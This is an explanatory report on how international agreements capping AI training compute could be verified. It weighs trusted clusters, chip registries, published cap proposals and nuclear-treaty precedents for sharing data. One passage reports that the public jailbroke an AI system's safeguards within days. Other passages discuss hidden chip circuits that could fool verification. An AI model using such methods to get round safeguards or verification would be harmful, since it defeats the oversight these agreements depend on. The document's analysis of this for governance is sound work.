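R is the same ratio before the first question, here 10^4. After ten answers, F = 10^(4 ÷ 1,024), or about 1.009, so the verifier knows the total to within about 1 percent, which is almost as much as it would have learned if the developer had told it the number.

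An agreement could limit the number of questions a verifier may ask. To leave a range of at least a factor of ten, it could allow at most two freely chosen thresholds, since the formula gives 10^(4 ÷ 2^2) = 10. But this limit works only if the verifier has no idea where in the range the total lies. A verifier that already suspected a total of 3.5 × 10^25 could ask about 3.4 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 and confirm its guess to within a few percent.

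The agreement therefore also has to fix the thresholds in advance. If the only threshold is the cap of 5 × 10^25, the verifier can ask about a finished run as often as it likes and learn only whether the total was above or below the cap. A second threshold of 10^25, above which some safety duty applies, would divide the possible totals into three bands. With k fixed thresholds there are k + 1 bands, and repeated questions cannot narrow the total further than one band.

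Fixed thresholds aren't enough to keep a run's compute secret while it is in progress, because the total keeps rising. The example run adds about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day and passes 10^25 FLOP on day 26. A verifier that knew the start date and got an answer every day could work out the daily rate to within about 4 percent. If it also knew that the run lasted 90 days, it could estimate the final total almost as accurately.

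Giving the verifier a single answer at the end of the run would avoid this, but would be too late to stop the run from breaking the cap. Checks on days 30, 60 and 90 would be a reasonable compromise. The verifier would learn only that the run passed 10^25 sometime in the first 30 days, and would still have two chances to intervene before the end.

The limit on questions should cover all of the verifier's tests together. If a verifier could write any test it liked, eight answers would be enough to find the number of layers in a model that has between 1 and 256. Stealing the weights this way would be impractical because the 540-billion-parameter model contains about 8.6 trillion bits at two bytes per parameter, but secrets that fit into a few numbers are much more exposed. Legal limits on reusing answers could discourage a verifier from exploiting them, but a trusted cluster that refuses extra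 questions would protect the developer even if the verifier ignored the law.

### Insecure chips, untrusted suppliers and stored data

#### Insecure chips

Confidential computing is only as secure as the chip it runs on. Baker and colleagues note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware protections. In 2020, for example, a graduate student used a laptop to defeat a certified Intel security technology. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

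Baker and colleagues respond that most of the checking can take place on separate equipment, which engineers can design for security instead of speed and add to existing data centers. They acknowledge that dedicated security devices have also had serious flaws. But a verifier would need to secure only a few thousand chips in a trusted cluster and could keep them under guard, whereas the inspected party would hold any chips with built-in checks. Trusted clusters therefore seem safer for a first agreement, though more cumbersome.

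#### Untrusted suppliers

To repeat a Chinese training run exactly, American inspectors may need Huawei chips in their trusted cluster, and those chips might contain a hidden circuit that would make a false transcript pass the check. China would have the same worry about Nvidia chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest several precautions. The developer could convert its code to run on chips that the verifier trusts, although results from different chips may match only approximately. The verifier could also take apart a random sample of the suspect chips, or compare their speed and power draw with predictions. Simulating the chips on trusted hardware would be the most direct test, but an expert told them it would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chips themselves, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

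None of these precautions is conclusive on its own, but together they would make a hidden circuit much harder to use, because it would have to produce the right false result for segments nobody could predict and also evade the other tests.

#### Long storage of sensitive data

Hashes are useful only if the developer can later produce the original files, which may include medical records, government secrets or users' private conversations. Some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep any of their data. Storing everything would also create a target for thieves. Cost is a smaller concern. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year's traffic from the 100,000-chip data center in their analysis would require at most about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost.

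Baker and colleagues propose storing less data for less time. Large customers could keep their own records, and small ones could be exempt. The verifier could choose a random sample by looking only at hashes, and the developer could then delete everything else. If the checks found nothing wrong, developers might keep the sample for only a few days.

Deleting records early makes later investigations harder. If a whistleblower reported a violation a year later, the verifier might have the hashes but nothing to compare them with. This is a greater problem for inference than for training, because developers already have reasons to keep their training data, such as finding errors and reusing it. A cap on training compute doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because the verifier may need users' prompts to confirm that the remaining chip-hours went to inference.

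## Which limits can be verified without judging safety

A trusted cluster can test a developer's records without exposing them, but an agreement still has to define what the developer must prove. A verifier can check a cap on training compute without judging whether a model is safe, but it would have to make that judgment itself to check a rule that models must be safe. Under other rules, the verifier relies on a safety judgment that a national regulator or the negotiators have already made.

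| Rule | Records the verifier needs | Finding | Who judges safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips or training compute | Chip registry; for training compute, also the declaration, data-center log and samples of the transcript | Over or under the cap | Whoever sets the cap |
| Threshold that triggers a national safety review | The same, plus a dated certificate of the review | Review done or not done | The national regulator |
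| Required score on an agreed test | The model's weights, and a transcript linking them to the declared run | Pass or fail | Whoever chooses the test and the pass mark |
| Model must be "safe enough" | All of these, plus evidence about safeguards, monitoring and the developer's own tests | An opinion about risk | The verifier |

### How each rule would work

A numerical cap on training compute requires the least judgment from inspectors. They may disagree about how much compute a run used, but their opinion of the model doesn't affect whether the run exceeded the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that treaties often use numerical limits because vaguer wording invites disputes. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to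 150 kilotons. A cap on the number of chips is simpler still, since inspectors only have to count them, but it restricts harmless uses of the chips as much as training.

A treaty could require every party to review the safety of models trained with more than an agreed amount of compute, leaving the judgment to national governments. Some domestic laws already attach safety duties to a compute threshold. The verifier would confirm that a training run had crossed the treaty's threshold, then ask the national regulator for a certificate of review. The certificate could include a hash of the weights to show that the regulator had reviewed this model rather than an older one. The verifier could also check whether the regulator had run an agreed list of tests.

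None of this would show whether the review was done well. If the regulator found the model dangerous and the government released it anyway, the verifier would still have to report compliance. A country that expects its rival's regulator to approve everything would gain little from such a rule. But governments might accept the rule more readily than the alternatives, because no foreign official could overrule them.

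If an agreement requires a test score, negotiators judge safety in advance when they choose the test and the pass mark. The verifier then runs the test in a trusted cluster and reports the result. However, a score depends partly on how hard the testers try. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old model do much better on an important test. A model might therefore score below a limit on dangerous abilities in January and above it in June, with the same weights.

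*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test of an AI system's safeguards. Testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make the system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement would have to specify how many people test a model, for how long and with what methods, and those choices would affect how much a pass means.

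Test results also come late, since a dangerous model may already exist by the time a verifier can test it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but say that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

A rule that a model must be "safe enough" would require the verifier to judge safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) mentions a domestic version in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. Suppose a treaty set the cap at a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If American assessors estimated 0.5 percent for a model and Chinese assessors estimated 2 percent, nobody could tell from a chip registry or training log who was right. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but even they disagreed about why.

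### Where published proposals set the limit

Proposals for a global cap on training compute go back at least to 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presented a draft modeled partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The caps in later proposals differ by a factor of 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four give a figure: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

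| Proposal | Bans training above (FLOP) | Requires approval or a license above (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | About 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No figure | About 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | About 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | About 320,000 |

The last column assumes the chips from the earlier examples, running at 40 percent utilization. The example run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be illegal under the two stricter proposals and would need a license under the other two. These license requirements are the nearest thing in the four proposals to a threshold that triggers a national review.

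Miotti and colleagues would also limit processing speed, to 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10^20. Those speeds equal 10,000 and 100,000 of the example's chips, so inspectors could check the limit largely by counting chips. If it applies to peak speed, the lower limit is more restrictive than the cap on training compute. A cluster at that limit, running at 40 percent utilization, would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, compared with less than ten months under Aguirre's limit.

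Each of these numbers depends on a judgment about danger. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they expected models of that size to be safe with the algorithms of 2025 and wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. An inspector can enforce a cap of 10^24 without agreeing with this reasoning, but the governments signing the agreement have to accept the number.

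### What one draft agreement lets its verifier see and decide

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it can be done safely. Their draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test a model for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to check whether developers complied with the limits.

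The verifier in the draft is a technical body overseen by a council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. Parties would give the technical body a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and update it every 90 days. They would need the body's approval to move AI chips. The size of the training run mainly determines what else the body sees and decides.

Developers can train below 10^22 FLOP without reporting anything. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal unless the technical body grants an exemption, so the body's main task is to establish whether a run that large took place. The draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by using less precise arithmetic.

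The verifier would have to judge much more for runs between those limits. Before training starts, the developer must submit all its code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can then ask for checkpoints, require tests of the finished model and pause a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", though the draft doesn't define "worrisome".

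Under the draft, inspectors can't take data or storage devices out of the building, and the developer can supervise and log their access. But the technical body has to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives or generates, unfiltered.

The draft's central rule is a simple cap, but this verifier does much more than count FLOP. Scher and colleagues give it the extra powers mainly so it can follow progress in AI and adjust the cap. An agreement without the middle category would need much less inspection, but the verifier would learn little about whether the cap was still low enough.

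### Choosing a threshold and changing it

A cap that is low enough today may soon be too high, because algorithms keep improving. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute required for a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. A model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years at the slowest of these rates, or in less than 14 months at the fastest.

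The draft by Scher and colleagues does not require anyone to report training below 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster it leaves unmonitored, could do that much computing in about a week. Lowering the cap a hundredfold would therefore also mean monitoring far smaller clusters, which are much harder to find. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which one consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on compute no longer work.

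Someone would have to decide when to lower the cap and by how much. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to act quickly, but note that this leaves open how an expert panel would choose the new number. They reject tests as the main trigger for restrictions because tests can't cover every risk. They would use tests to adjust the threshold instead, when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. A simple formula for this would be:

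New cap = old cap × (compute now needed for a reference score ÷ compute needed before)

Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and the first model to reach the reference score needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If a later model reaches that score with a quarter of the compute, 2 × 10^24, the cap also falls to a quarter, 2.5 × 10^24. Nobody has to judge safety to calculate the new cap, but choosing the test does require that judgment, because the cap responds only to progress in what the test measures. Developers could also lower the cap for everyone by training a small model on the test questions, or keep it high by hiding an efficient new method.

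A separate body, perhaps a scientific panel, could test models and propose thresholds for governments to approve. Inspectors would then only have to apply the latest number. Scher and colleagues put technical reviews and the monitoring of chip use in different divisions of their technical body. They also point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments.

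Separating the two jobs would keep inspectors out of arguments about danger, but the panel would still need some of the inspectors' information. To learn how much compute a given ability requires, the panel needs each model's test score and compute total. The inspectors could give the panel a range instead of the exact total, but the threshold would then be less precise.

A panel also could not force a powerful country to accept the limit it chose. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider an agreement that relies on chips with built-in controls and limits the size of clusters of chips that lack them. They expect an international body to follow the state of the art. But a country that can make its own chips could ignore a new limit, so they conclude that governments would have to keep renegotiating. Limits could also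 be loosened if oversight worked well or developers found ways to make certain abilities less dangerous.

The procedure matters most when governments disagree. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it by consensus, so either the United States or China could restore a higher cap by withholding approval. Negotiators could reverse this default by scheduling cuts in advance, for example dividing the cap by three every year unless both countries agree to stop. That pace would match the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress but be far slower than the fastest.

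### Exempting safety research

Some research on making AI safer involves training large models. A researcher might, for example, test whether a method for preventing deception still works on a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would prohibit this experiment. The finished model would be as capable as one trained for profit, and the compute records would look the same in both cases.

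Scher and colleagues' draft lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. An exempt project can exceed the 10^24 cap under supervision, but either council member can veto the exemption. A verifier with this power must decide whether an experiment is worthwhile and whether the resulting model would be too dangerous to create.

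Many safety tests wouldn't need an exemption, because the draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, and asking an existing model questions doesn't adjust them. Retraining a model to find out what dangerous things it could learn is a training run, and for models that predate the agreement it would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

An agreement could reduce the need to judge what counts as safety research by giving each party a fixed annual compute allowance for it. If the allowance were 5 × 10^24 FLOP, to be used in a jointly guarded building, inspectors could check how much compute was used and where, without reviewing its purpose. But a party could use the allowance to build more capable models and call the work safety research. Preventing that would again require someone to examine the experiments.

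The draft also restricts research that doesn't involve large training runs. Scher and colleagues argue that better methods would otherwise undermine the cap, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. The restriction covers research that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and the technical body would decide which projects qualify. A cap without this restriction would avoid those decisions, but it would have to be lowered faster to offset better methods.

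### Resolving unclear evidence

Evidence about compliance can be inconclusive even when the rule is a number. In the earlier accounting example, a verifier could not rule out 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden training. Added to the declared run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would be below a cap of 5 × 10^25. Under a cap of 10^24, the hidden training alone could be nearly eight times the limit.

The verifier can report that the evidence is insufficient without judging safety. It could state the largest amount of hidden training consistent with the evidence, or add "unable to determine" to the possible findings of "compliant" and "in violation". An agreement can also specify in advance what happens when the evidence is insufficient. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a party to switch off chips if the technical body can't get enough assurance about their use. Inspectors still have to decide how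 much assurance is enough, which is a judgment about evidence rather than safety.

The danger of the suspected model matters more when governments decide how to respond. Under the draft, an accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer doesn't resolve the matter, the council can order an inspection, but only by consensus. As long as the United States and China are the only members, either could block an inspection of its own site. Each country would therefore rely heavily on its own intelligence.

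The draft allows parties, as a last resort, to take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, against a project aimed at superintelligence. These actions must be necessary and proportionate. To decide whether a strike was proportionate, a government would have to estimate how dangerous the project was, and the verifier's FLOP total would be only part of the evidence.

### Deciding when the agreement may end

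A compute limit doesn't itself determine when it should end. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mainly cover countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim. For AI, Finke grades several conditions for raising or removing a compute limit on accuracy and verifiability. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have been dealt with, and verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell that it has been met.

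| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High |
| Countries have created a joint AI project | Medium | High |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium |

Only the condition that requires a judgment about safety has high accuracy. The others are easier to check, but they can be met while the danger remains. A fixed expiry date gives developers time to prepare for a rush when the limit ends. An absence of incidents is weak evidence about more powerful models that nobody has been allowed to train, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident deliberately.

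Governments could ask a council of experts whether research has advanced enough. Finke expects disagreements here too, since a government might worry more about unemployment than the experts do, or be more willing to take risks. Asking the council narrower questions would help, such as whether researchers can now explain all of a capable model's outputs. Finke doesn't consider any one such achievement sufficient, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure this one.

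Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The cap would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. This plan again separates the inspectors from the people who judge safety. But it gives a country that dislikes the cap a reason to reject every proposal, because an extension requires agreement.

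Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement of unlimited duration. They suggest lifting restrictions only after conditions are met, such as that alignment research has succeeded for years and experts agree its methods would work on superintelligence. Under their draft, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable all its clusters above the 16-chip limit. Finke recommends only four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. With a longer notice period, a country outside the agreement might catch up before the members could respond.

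### How growing compute could shorten a pause

An agreement may become harder to sustain as the parties' stocks of chips grow, even if they never dispute the cap. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research and keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it resumes after 24 months, it needs only 5.74 months because it has far more computing power. The visible gap between the two countries is the same in both cases, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the violation and respond.

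Gan calls this the agreement's clock. A shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. The condition for cooperation is:

ξ ÷ w ≤ G ÷ η

Here w is the response time in months, G is what a country gains from cooperating instead of racing, η is the cost of monitoring, and ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. The left side is the amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most a country would pay for.

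Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to a mutual pause, 3.2 to successful cheating and 1.0 to an open race. G is therefore 1.5, and ξ is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.383. With a monitoring cost of 27, cooperation requires a response time of at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which cooperation is sustainable |
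|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never sustainable |

These dates depend on assumptions that Gan chose for illustration, and he warns against reading them as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. In the main example:

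- Compute doubles every six months, and research capacity doubles every 12.
- The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader.
- The leader can resume work immediately after it discovers cheating.
- If the leader cheats instead, the follower always has 12 months to respond.
- Inspectors may miss cheating, but they never accuse an innocent country.
- A country suffers a decisive loss if its rival overtakes it during the pause.

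The last two assumptions seem especially doubtful. Power-monitoring experiments have produced false alarms, and investigating them would add to the cost. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits until the pause ends still reaches the most advanced level first, even after the follower has overtaken it. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for military advantage.

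The extra 6.6 months from matching safety research may be a reason to give the verifier a broader role, but experts would then have to judge the research results. In the model, this research reduces the chance of catastrophe during the pause by about a third, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge equals the leader's at every date, which a verifier couldn't confirm by counting the chip-hours each country uses for safety research.

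A limit on chips would address the problem more directly, since the response time shrinks only because compute grows. Scher and colleagues' draft allows the council to restrict annual chip production for a similar reason. Inspectors could check that limit by counting chips, without assessing anyone's safety research. But the limit would also slow the growth of ordinary AI services.

### A narrow or a broad verifier

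Rivals can more easily accept a verifier that only checks a number against a cap, because this requires less openness than judging whether a model is safe. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. His monitoring costs leave out that threat, so they probably understate what a country loses by admitting inspectors.

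Governments can also agree on a cap for different reasons. One may fear that AI will escape human control, another that it will destabilize the balance of power or cause mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues expect support from people who don't share their main concern. If the rule were instead that models must be "safe enough", these governments would have to agree on which dangers count and how much of each to accept.

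The case against a narrow verifier is that a compute cap may allow a dangerous model and block a harmless one. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, for example, would prevent developers from training new models with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, even though its weights are already public. A broad verifier could stop the dangerous model and allow the harmless one if its judgments were reliable and both governments accepted them.

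A cap of 10^24 would block many harmless models but allow fewer dangerous ones, while a cap of 10^27 would block fewer harmless models but allow more dangerous ones. Adding a narrow test for a few agreed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, could catch some dangerous models under a high cap without requiring the verifier to judge safety in general. The test would miss any danger the negotiators hadn't thought to include.

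## Who may use verification data, and for what

A verifier with a narrow task still collects information that others would like to use. A safety regulator could use training totals to decide which models to examine first, while a rival government could use them to plan its own chip purchases. An agreement therefore needs purpose limits, which are rules about who may receive verification data and what they may do with it. Governments have already negotiated such rules for nuclear material, nuclear tests and missiles, and the rules differ widely.

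### Nuclear safeguards

IAEA inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the IAEA's template for its agreements with countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under the template, inspections have the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that promise, and the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A country can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors may examine them.

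The IAEA may not pass on what it learns to "any State, organization or person". It can, however, give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties. It can also publish summaries if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree. The older rules reproduced in IAEA (2026) similarly allow staff to disclose a secret only to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has authorized to know it for safeguards work.

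Reactor safety is mainly the job of national regulators, which license and inspect plants. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, governments also report regularly on the safety of their nuclear power plants and review one another's reports at meetings. The discussions at those meetings are confidential, and each government decides what evidence to put in its report.

The IAEA has its own safety experts. It created a Department of Nuclear Safety and Security in 2002, according to NTI's *Reflections on Safeguards Culture* (2022). But the secrecy clause has no exception for safety, and these experts don't need safeguards data for "official duties in connection with safeguards", so the clause appears to bar the inspectors from giving it to them.

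The inspected country keeps the original records, so it can still give the same information to its safety regulator. The template requires each country to run its own accounting system for nuclear material. The IAEA checks the results with independent measurements and reports how much material is unaccounted for, with a margin of error, much as an AI verifier might report unexplained chip-hours.

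The IAEA has used this template for more than 50 years, so a verifier can evidently do its job without sharing data with safety officials, even those in the same organization. The separation does little harm to nuclear safety, because an inspector who weighs uranium learns almost nothing about whether a reactor's cooling pumps work. But a training transcript contains much of the evidence a safety regulator would want, so the same secrecy rule would withhold far more safety information from AI regulators.

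### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its preparatory organization, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. The treaty's rules for sensor data are nearly the opposite of the IAEA's. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), requires the organization to give every party equal access to all the data, raw and processed. Parties must keep confidential anything they receive in confidence and use it only in connection with their treaty rights and duties. But the treaty states that its provisions don't restrict the international exchange of data for scientific purposes.

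On-site inspections have stricter rules. They may be used only to find out whether a nuclear explosion has taken place and, if possible, who caused it. The inspected country may protect sensitive sites and information unrelated to the treaty.

The CTBTO began sharing data for tsunami warnings after the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004. Its data center had listed the earthquake in a first bulletin within two hours, according to NucNet, but the region had no integrated warning system. In March 2005, the CTBTO decided to explore how to give its data to warning centers. It now supplies UNESCO-recognized centers under formal arrangements, according to the United Nations (2022). When an earthquake struck Japan on March 11, 2011, more than 20 stations sent data to these centers in real time. Arms Control Association's *CTBT Monitors Assist in Fukushima Aftermath* reports the CTBTO's statement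 that its data arrives up to three minutes faster than data from other sources.

The same earthquake led to the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. CTBTO's *Nuclear Emergency Response* reports that a station about 200 kilometers away detected radioactive particles the next day. By March 16, the plume had reached the west coast of the United States. CTBTO member states and scientists at more than 1,200 institutions already had access to the data, but the IAEA and the World Health Organization, which needed it to advise governments and the public, did not request it until March 17, six days after the earthquake. The CTBTO then began sharing it with them.

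The CTBTO has since joined the committee that coordinates international responses to nuclear emergencies. It says it also has a standing arrangement with the IAEA to provide real-time measurements and to confirm when its stations have detected nothing.

The test-ban network is evidence that verification data can serve public safety without harming the treaty, and that parties should decide before an emergency who will receive the data. The Fukushima data also revealed conditions inside the plant, because the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed to a damaged reactor.

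But the network mostly measures earthquakes, sound and air. Japan revealed nothing secret or useful to rivals when a warning center learned the strength of an earthquake. A data-center log describes one company's work, and a warning based on it could reveal to rivals what the company has built. Governments also agree on what a tsunami is, but not on what counts as an AI emergency.

### Missile telemetry

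Some measurements show both compliance and performance. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited their warheads and the total throw-weight of their missiles, roughly the payload the missiles can carry. During a flight test, a missile broadcasts measurements known as telemetry. START generally required the testing country to leave these broadcasts unencrypted and to hand over recordings and the information needed to read them within 50 days.

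The testing country also had to supply a record of the missile's acceleration. The treaty text, which FAS also publishes, asks for at least five values a second, with a precision better than 0.1 meters per second squared. Acceleration is useful because it depends on mass:

Mass = thrust ÷ acceleration

If a missile's engine produces 100,000 newtons of thrust and the missile accelerates at 20 meters per second squared, its mass at that moment is 5,000 kilograms, ignoring gravity. An error of 0.1 in the acceleration changes the answer by only about 25 kilograms, so an analyst who knew the thrust could estimate the payload closely. According to the official analysis in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the acceleration record was meant to help determine throw-weight and the number of warheads released. A rival could also use the same record to learn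 how well the missile performed.

The negotiators let countries keep some missile information secret. A country could encrypt certain data about the front section of one existing missile type in up to two tests a year. It also didn't have to explain the format of data broadcast by reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads.

New START, which took effect in 2011, greatly reduced the exchange. It limited the two countries to sharing telemetry from at most five launches a year. Under the rules published by the US Department of Defense, the testing country decided which launches to offer and could hide the telemetry from the rest. The exchange excluded reentry-vehicle data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reported that the two sides agreed to share data on only one launch each for 2012.

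New START didn't limit throw-weight, so inspectors had less need for telemetry. During negotiations, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote that US intelligence agencies would probably prefer to keep the telemetry exchange, but that it might not be necessary for verification. The Arms Control Association stated the general principle that a verification measure has to help monitor or encourage compliance with an agreed limit, and that better intelligence isn't a sufficient reason to include one. Applied to AI, this principle would let a verifier enforcing a compute cap ask for a training total, but not for the program that scored a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

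The United States and Russia extended New START by five years in 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022), so it ran out in February 2026. Russia had already suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). A country can therefore stop sharing data when relations worsen, but it can't take back what it has already shared.

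START is evidence that rivals will exchange performance data if they need it to check a limit. However, each side could already watch many of the other's missile tests from outside, whereas training runs take place indoors. A stolen training transcript would also give the thief the model, while an acceleration record doesn't contain instructions for building the missile.

### How much monitoring is too much

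The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general explanation for why some of these exchanges were acceptable and others weren't. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the security of the country being monitored. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

Their model has one country that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. The first country won't cheat if it expects to lose at least as much as it gains:

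δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

- τ is the chance that monitoring detects cheating in a given period.
- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in that period.
- S is the total benefit of keeping the deal, compared with what the two countries would have if it collapsed.
- G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if the deal collapses.
- k is the cost of arming.
- δ is how much the countries value the next period relative to this one.

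If δ is 0.95, λ is 0.2, S is 2, G is 5 and k is 0.1, monitoring must have at least a 31 percent chance of detecting cheating in each period. If successful cheating were worth twice as much (G = 10), that chance would have to be 93 percent.

The second condition sets an upper limit on monitoring. Inspectors may learn about weaknesses unrelated to the agreement that their government could exploit in a war or an arms race. If they learn too much, their government would gain more from exploiting those weaknesses than from keeping the deal. Suppose this happens once monitoring can detect cheating 60 percent of the time. In the first example, the countries can choose any detection rate between 31 and 60 percent. In the second, no rate meets both conditions, so they can't make a deal.

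Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several historical negotiations. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections of presidential palaces and the office in charge of Saddam Hussein's security. That office also handled hiding the weapons programs, so inspectors couldn't investigate the concealment without learning about Saddam's security. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

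The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized they couldn't accept the same intrusion at home. The treaty instead allowed more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

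These cases fit the theory well, but they don't prove that the trade-off was decisive, because a government can cite security when it has other reasons to refuse. In an example from Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections more to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence than to protect its strength. AI companies might also exaggerate how much a record would help a rival, so negotiators should ask what the rival could do with it.

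According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst when other secrets are in the same place as the thing under inspection. That is a serious problem for AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. One data center might serve a chatbot, train a new model and plan military operations. A chip registry exposes few of these activities, while a detailed log could expose all of them. Technical limits on the information a check releases help by letting a country safely accept more monitoring.

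Another solution is a third-party monitor that reveals only whether a country complied. In principle this removes the trade-off, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a country may suspect the monitor of favoring its rival, or fear that the rival's spies will infiltrate it, as American spies reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

### Four designs for AI data

An agreement on AI could keep the data with the verifier, route it through national authorities, release some of it in emergencies or share an agreed part of it regularly.

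| Design | Who receives the data | Permitted use | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance only | The verifier | Deciding whether a party kept the limit | IAEA safeguards |
| National intermediary | Each party's own authority, which gives the verifier what it needs | Compliance abroad, safety regulation at home | National accounting for nuclear material |
| Emergency release | The verifier, and named recipients after a triggering event | Responding to the emergency | Fukushima |
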